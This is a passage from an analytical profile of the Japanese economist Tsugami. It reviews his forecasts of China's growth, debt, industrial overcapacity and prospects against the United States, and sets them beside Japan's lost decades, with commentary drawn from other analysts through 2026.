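| 2012–2015 | Slowing to 5% by 2015 | 7.5% a year |
| 2016–2019 | Slowing from 5% towards 3% | 6.6% a year |
| 2020–2023 | Slowing from 3% towards 2% | 4.7% a year |
| First half of 2025 | 2% | About 5.3% |

China's economy slightly more than doubled over the twelve years to 2023, according to official figures. At 5 percent a year, it would have grown by 80 percent. Growth averaged less than 5 percent from 2020 to 2023, but those years include the pandemic.

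There are two possible defences of the forecast. One is that official growth figures were too high. Tsugami suspected officials of padding them, because in early 2013 they reported growth of 7.7 percent while electricity use rose by only 4.1 percent and rail freight fell. This is suggestive, but an economy moving from heavy industry to services needs less power and freight for the same output. The other defence is that China delayed the slowdown by borrowing more. Tsugami's later figures show debt nearly doubling relative to GDP between 2009 and 2024. That supports his diagnosis, but he had thought that growth through borrowing was already close to its limit.

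His prediction about the United States has held up better, at least at market exchange rates. Kwan and the Tokyo Foundation both forecast that China's GDP would pass America's in 2026, but that year has arrived and China is still behind. China's GDP was 54.6 percent of America's in 2013, rose to about three-quarters in 2021, and fell to about 65 percent in 2023. Even Kwan's pessimistic assumptions imply about 72 percent for 2023.

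That shortfall came from exchange rates and prices rather than slow growth, since China grew faster than Kwan's pessimistic scenario assumed. The yuan lost value against the dollar, and American prices rose much faster than Chinese ones, which increased the dollar value of American output. So Tsugami was right about the ranking partly for reasons outside his growth forecast, although the overinvestment he had warned about helps explain why Chinese prices were so weak.

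Purchasing power parity (PPP) gives the opposite result. The Lowy Institute's *Revising down the rise of China* explains that this method corrects for price differences between countries. If a haircut costs 35 yuan in China and 20 dollars in the United States, a market rate of 7 yuan to the dollar values the Chinese haircut at 5 dollars, while PPP treats the two as roughly equal. Because many things are cheaper in China, its economy looks much larger under PPP. By this measure it passed the American economy in 2014, according to *Chugoku shinkokoku nekusasu* (Suehiro, Tajima and Marukawa, 2018), and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put it at 1.3 times the American level in 2025.

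The 2013 paper had put China at only three-quarters of the American level by PPP. Most of the jump came from an international survey published in 2014, which found that Chinese prices were lower than statisticians had assumed.

Tsugami quotes the IMF's PPP figure and still maintains that China's GDP will not pass America's, so he clearly means GDP at market rates. That is the better measure of what China can buy or lend abroad. But he used the comparison to calm fears about Chinese power, and the PPP figure also matters for judging that power because China pays its soldiers and builds its warships at Chinese prices.

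Other forecasters have since moved towards Tsugami's view. In 2022 Fukumoto, a professor at Osaka University of Economics, thought it most likely that China would grow by an average of 4.2 percent a year between 2020 and 2035 and come close to the United States without passing it. He gave a 20 percent chance that growth would average only 3.6 percent and the gap would widen after 2035. That worse outcome is now his central forecast. His two main reasons, a shrinking number of home buyers and the government's close control of private business, resemble arguments in Tsugami's book. But Fukumoto thinks it too early to say that China has peaked, because its GDP per head is about a sixth of America's, as Japan's was in 1960. He also does not expect a financial crisis.

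Whether China's economy will ever overtake that of the United States is still in dispute. The Lowy Institute finds that China would probably become the largest economy even with growth of only 2 to 3 percent a year, though without a meaningful lead. In a model by Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026), American growth overtakes Chinese growth by 2034. For its economy to match the American one in size by then, China would have had to gain about 4 percent a year on the United States from 2023. The Japan Center for Economic Research expects Chinese growth to average 4.1 percent between 2026 and 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's Growth Rate to Average 4.1% Over Next Five Years*. If the United States grows by about 2 percent, China would make only about half the necessary gain through growth, and the rest would have to come from a stronger yuan or faster-rising Chinese prices.

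## Think-tank affiliations and recent analysis, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 Tsugami had probably added two adjunct fellowships to his consultancy work. One is at the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes as affiliated with the Foreign Ministry. JIIA conducts research, makes policy proposals and holds talks with foreign think tanks, according to its *2024（令和 6）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2025). The other is at the Nakasone Peace Institute, a non-profit that the former prime minister Yasuhiro Nakasone founded in 1988. In *2026年の対中施策と短期・長期的設計* (2026), the Nakasone institute's China and Taiwan study group advised the Japanese government to strengthen Japan's defences while keeping up dialogue and trade with China. The report does not name Tsugami.

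The dates of his appointments at the two institutes are not on record. The Nakasone institute took its founder's name in 2018, and the Sasakawa profile lists both fellowships alongside a book published "last July", probably the one from 2017. If so, he held both posts by the first half of 2018. He was still at JIIA in May 2026, when he signed a magazine essay as an adjunct fellow there. He may have left the Nakasone institute, since he did not mention it in that byline or in those of the previous year, but he does not always list all his titles. He signed a long paper in 2025 only as director of his own firm.

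On 27 November 2018 Tsugami moderated a seminar on the U.S.-China trade war. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Expert seminar analyzing the U.S.-China trade war and the Chinese economy* (2018) misprints his first name as "Tatsuya" and reports only what his two Chinese guests said. The economist Jia Kang expected trade wars to come and go, and thought that China had become arrogant too. Xu Xiaonian, of the China Europe International Business School, warned that China must avoid Japan's "lost two decades" and said that China simply copied American innovation. Tsugami later took up Xu's warning about stagnation, but came to a very different view of Chinese technology.

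Tsugami published another book, 『米中対立の先に待つもの』 ("What Awaits Beyond the US-China Confrontation"), in 2022, after the Sasakawa foundation had counted six. He wrote for Nippon.com until at least July 2024. Since then his most regular outlet has been the magazine of the Japan Institute for Overseas Investment (JOI). JOI's *海外投融資 2025年度実績* (2026) shows that his column, "China at a Crossroads", appeared every two months and covered tariffs, free trade, public finance and TikTok.

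### Debts that nobody writes off

*Medium- to Long-Term Prospects of the Chinese Economy* (Tsugami, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of Tsugami's views. He wrote it for a workshop on whether a "Pax Sinica" was coming, in which China would support global stability as the United States had done. The paper gives his assessment as of late August, and the Society of Security and Diplomatic Policy Studies, a Japanese policy group, listed it that October.

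He begins with the investment boom that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when local governments that had competed for foreign factories began to compete by borrowing to build. Fixed-asset investment totaled 747 trillion yuan between 2010 and 2024. As returns fell, old loans took longer to repay and new ones accumulated. China's debt rose from 147 percent of GDP at the start of 2009 to 286 percent at the end of 2024.

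Falling returns would normally discourage lenders, but Chinese lenders relied on an implicit government guarantee. They expected the state to ensure that debts were rolled over or repaid, although it had made no legal promise to do so. When a state company, or a private one important to the local economy, could not repay a loan, officials arranged an extension. The borrower stayed in business and kept paying interest that its earnings did not cover. Tsugami compares this to a company that keeps paying high salaries to idle employees.

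He estimates that interest on loans that should have been written off now comes to about 4 trillion yuan a year. That is about 2.9 percent of China's 2025 GDP, which METI gives as 140.2 trillion yuan. If the average interest rate were 4 percent, the loans would total 100 trillion yuan, or roughly a quarter of all the debt in the economy.

Tsugami likens these interest payments to a heavy tax on productive business, with the proceeds going through the banks to cash-rich state companies and the wealthy. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that pays its interest with a new loan takes nothing from healthy businesses that year, though its debt and the eventual loss grow. Some of the interest also returns to ordinary savers through their deposits.

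Tsugami expects that writing off the loans would bring on a balance-sheet recession, in which households and firms cut spending to repay debt after their assets have lost value, and that consumption and investment would stay depressed for five to ten years. In *中央経済工作会議から26年の中国経済を占う* (Tsugami, 2026), an essay on the leadership's economic plans, he explained why Xi Jinping's government in particular avoids this. Xi has promised to raise income per head to the level of a middling developed country by 2035, which requires China to double its 2020 GDP. China still needs growth of about 4.4 percent a year to meet that target, which would be unattainable after a large write-off.

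Raising household spending also faces a political obstacle. Tsugami notes that private business provides about 60 percent of China's GDP and 80 percent of its jobs, but that the state owns most of the wealth. Local governments made huge gains from selling land-use rights during the property boom. He thinks households will not spend much more until they get a larger share of that wealth, which would mean reducing the state's control over the economy. Subsidies for replacing cars and appliances are easier, but he expects families who use them to buy less of something else.

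Officials have therefore moved the losses from one party to another. They told state banks to lend developers more to complete unfinished flats, which shifted the losses to the banks. They also asked local governments to buy unsold homes for public housing, but a high price strains the local budget and a low one can push the developer into liquidation. Beijing let local governments replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden, expensive short-term debt with cheaper long-term bonds, but this did not reduce what they owed.

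Tsugami used the developer Vanke to show how delay increases losses. Vanke was known as the best-run of the large developers, and it kept operating by selling assets and borrowing from its main shareholder, a state-owned metro company in Shenzhen. By December 2025 it was asking creditors for more time to repay, and some refused. In his view, every year of delay had added interest to a loss that someone would have to accept anyway.

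China can nevertheless delay for a long time. The central government's own debt is only about 25 percent of GDP, and China is the world's third-largest net creditor, after Germany and Japan. Tsugami argues that domestic savers can easily absorb more government bonds. If heavy issuance began to push up interest rates, the central bank could buy bonds, as the Bank of Japan did under Haruhiko Kuroda, or supply the big state banks with money to buy them. He thinks a version of this has begun, because the central bank provided cash around the time of three recent special bond issues worth about 2.3 trillion yuan.

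The 25 percent figure makes Beijing look richer than it is, because it leaves out local debts that the central government may have to take over. But the argument fixes a weakness in Tsugami's 2013 forecast, which assumed that growth through borrowing was near its limit. He now expects stagnation without a sudden collapse.

### Technology and overcapacity

Tsugami is far more positive about Chinese technology. He calls China the world's second scientific and technological power and its manufacturing the strongest anywhere. He mainly credits China's abundance of scientists and engineers, the result of policies that go back to the 1980s. Manufacturers can also find almost any part within China, sell to a vast home market where competition is fierce, and get financial help from local governments.

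He treats artificial intelligence mainly as evidence of this strength. When the Chinese company DeepSeek announced its AI success in January 2025, technology shares rose and the mood of the whole economy improved, because many Chinese concluded that they had broken through an American blockade. He also points to AI-powered humanoid robots, on sale for about $20,000, as a possible successor to the boom in electric vehicles. He is more measured about semiconductors. American export restrictions hurt China significantly, but they also pushed it to make more chips at home, and he expects it to capture a large part of the world market for simpler, high-volume chips.

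Tsugami argues that the same local governments have built far too much capacity. Chinese factories can make more lithium batteries, electric vehicles and air conditioners than the whole world buys, and about twice as many solar panels. He traces this to value-added tax, which is charged on the difference between a company's sales and what it buys from suppliers. Local governments keep half of what companies in their area pay. Because wages are not deductible, a factory that makes no profit can still owe the tax, so a city may gain from a plant that was a bad investment.

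Cities therefore subsidise local champions such as the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL, and promise new firms money from their own investment funds. Many cities pick the same industries because they follow Beijing's preferences. Its current slogan, "new quality productive forces", stands for growth led by advanced technology and high-end manufacturing. The central government has since started a campaign against "involution", meaning ruinous price-cutting. Tsugami suspects that local officials cause much of this price-cutting because they are short of revenue and press companies to meet sales and tax targets, which the companies cut prices to reach. This part of his case is weaker than the rest, because he writes that such pressure is "easy to imagine" and then that it is happening all over China, without giving an example.

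Because demand in China is weak, its manufacturers export goods they can't sell at home. China makes about 29 percent of the world's manufactured goods, and its trade surplus reached about a trillion dollars in 2024. When one country shuts out a Chinese product, exporters send it to countries that remain open, which then have more reason to raise their own barriers. Tsugami fears a collapse of trade like that of the 1930s.

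He proposes that China limit its own exports by agreement with its trading partners. He thinks Beijing might accept because it would rather negotiate than have others impose tariffs, and because Chinese companies would escape a price war in which almost none of them make money. Beijing could also use export licences to control local governments that ignore its instructions. A Chinese trade expert told him that China was already discussing minimum prices for electric cars with the European Union.

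WTO rules prohibit such restraints, as Tsugami knew from the onion dispute, but he considers the ban minor compared with the survival of free trade. His old ministry, MITI, began a similar scheme in 1981, limiting the number of cars that Japanese companies shipped to the United States. He does not discuss the higher prices that American buyers paid for those cars as a result.

### Why he expects no Pax Sinica

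Tsugami does not think China can take over America's role. He still believes China's GDP will not overtake America's unless the United States forfeits its lead. That could happen through deeper political division, or through AI spreading so fast that it causes mass unemployment among the middle class and above. He mentions the second possibility only in passing.

His main argument concerns trade and money. After the Second World War, the United States also had huge factories and large trade surpluses. It gave western Europe aid through the Marshall Plan that at one time exceeded its surplus, so Europeans could buy American goods and became used to dealing in dollars. Later the United States ran deficits, which gave other countries a market and more dollars. China would have to give away over a trillion dollars a year to do the same. It has generally refused even to cancel its Belt and Road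 loans to poor countries, giving them more time to repay instead, because it fears the public would ask why the money was not being spent at home.

Tsugami returned to this in March 2026, after the Communist Party's journal published a speech in which Xi called for a currency that other countries would hold in their reserves. Companies had used the yuan for 39 percent of China's goods trade in the first three quarters of 2025, about four times the share in 2017, and China's own payments system had more than 1,400 participating institutions. Tsugami concluded that the yuan had become a useful backup for countries afraid of American financial sanctions. But he thought reserve status was still far off, because China had no easy way to supply the world with yuan and the party was uneasy about markets it could not control.

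He also examined a claim by Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese state banks hold about $3 trillion in foreign assets on top of the official reserves. Tsugami agreed that the government controlled this money but objected to calling it a reserve, since much of it was in loans that could not quickly be turned into cash. If Setser was right, China had become more exposed to the dollar over the past decade while appearing to move away from it.

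"No Pax Sinica" is a fairly safe conclusion, because a Pax Sinica would require China to match a role that only the United States has played in this form. It is harder to judge whether China could dominate its own region. Tsugami thinks Southeast Asia may become China's economic sphere of influence, since Chinese companies have moved assembly plants there to avoid American tariffs and now supply them with parts from China. He expects the outcome to depend on how far China's economy slows and on whether countries such as Japan can replace some of what the United States withdraws.

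His forecast for the tariff talks was largely accurate. In August 2025 he expected China to offer modest concessions in return for a cut in the 20 percent tariff that Washington had linked to fentanyl, and he expected Donald Trump to praise them extravagantly. Trump halved the tariff when he met Xi that October, in a deal that included Chinese soybean purchases.

### The comparison with Japan

China's delay in dealing with bad debts, its weak spending and its public pessimism remind Tsugami of Japan thirty years earlier. Consumer prices had barely risen since the spring of 2023, and he worried that people would expect this to continue and put off purchases, as the Japanese had. In his January 2026 essay he wrote that China's GDP was growing about one percentage point more slowly before adjustment for inflation than after it, much as Japan's had in the 2000s. He warned of a "lost decade" unless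 the government changed course.

Kajitani Kai, an economist at Kobe University, sees China's slump as different from Japan's. In a 2026 interview with the university, he said that companies drove Japan's bubble by investing in land and commercial property. In China, the state owns most of the land, and the bubble was in flats that households bought as security for old age, sometimes two or three at a time. He said the effects have been less dramatic than in Japan and have not spread far beyond property. Manufacturers have kept their capacity, and wealthy city-dwellers still have money, which they now invest abroad.

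Kajitani identifies a real difference that helps explain how Chinese companies can lead the world in electric cars while shops at home struggle. Japanese companies spent years repaying debt after their land lost value, whereas in China much of that burden has fallen on households. But state ownership of land also spreads the damage, because local governments relied on land sales for revenue. Tsugami reports that some have cut civil servants' pay and failed to pay their contractors on time. Kajitani himself says that consumption has frozen and that companies must look abroad for customers, which is hard to reconcile with a slump confined to property. Tsugami's argument is stronger on this point, although his comparison works better for deflation and delay than for the condition of industry.

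Some Chinese observers draw a more hopeful lesson from Japan, whose companies invested abroad for decades and earned income that softened the effect of slow growth at home. Tsugami calculates that China would need around 8 trillion yuan a year in foreign investment income to match Japan's, which is about 6 percent of GDP. To earn that much, Chinese companies would have to sell perhaps $3 trillion to $6 trillion abroad, compared with total Chinese exports of about $3.6 trillion in 2024. He doubts that the world could absorb those sales on top of China's exports. Japan also needed more than thirty years to build up its investments.

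China reported growth of 5.0 percent for the first quarter of 2026, above the 4.8 percent economists had expected and a challenge to Tsugami's pessimism. In his May 2026 essay, he rejected the habit of dismissing such numbers as padded and checked each component. Consumption reportedly supplied nearly half of the growth, though retail sales had risen by only 2.4 percent. He found this less suspicious than it looked, because retail figures exclude government consumption and most services. He remained doubtful about investment, which needed to grow by about 4.7 percent to make its stated contribution. The separate investment statistics showed a rise of 1.7 percent, with property still falling by more than 10 percent.

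Tsugami was most interested in producer prices, which had begun to rise after falling for 41 months. The government's campaign against price-cutting had helped, but the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed prices up most sharply by raising the cost of oil and other materials. Japan's recent inflation had also begun with import costs. Real wages fell there, but company profits and tax revenue grew and the economy felt livelier. Tsugami thought China might get some of the same relief, though it would still need to revive demand and repair its balance sheets. The oil shortage also brought a rush of foreign orders for Chinese electric cars and solar equipment, which would use up part of the excess capacity.

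Guo Kai and Zhu He, of the China Finance 40 Forum, were more confident. According to Jia and Jiang (2026), in *China's economy has finally turned the corner*, they believed the property slump and industrial overcapacity were starting to clear on their own, and that a mild but lasting recovery could follow without a large stimulus.

The next figures supported Tsugami's view. Growth slowed to 4.3 percent in the second quarter, according to Kiyoyuki Seguchi of the Canon Institute for Global Studies, who visited Wuhan, Beijing and Shanghai in July. Prices of existing homes had stopped falling in the four biggest cities but were still dropping in smaller cities, which had too many unsold homes. Japanese companies selling to China's chip and AI industries were doing extremely well. Tsugami had thought in December that the government would probably keep its growth target for the year at around 5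 percent, but it had since lowered the target to between 4.5 and 5 percent, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Growth in the first half was 4.7 percent, so officials expected to meet the lower target, and in late July the party leadership decided against another large stimulus.
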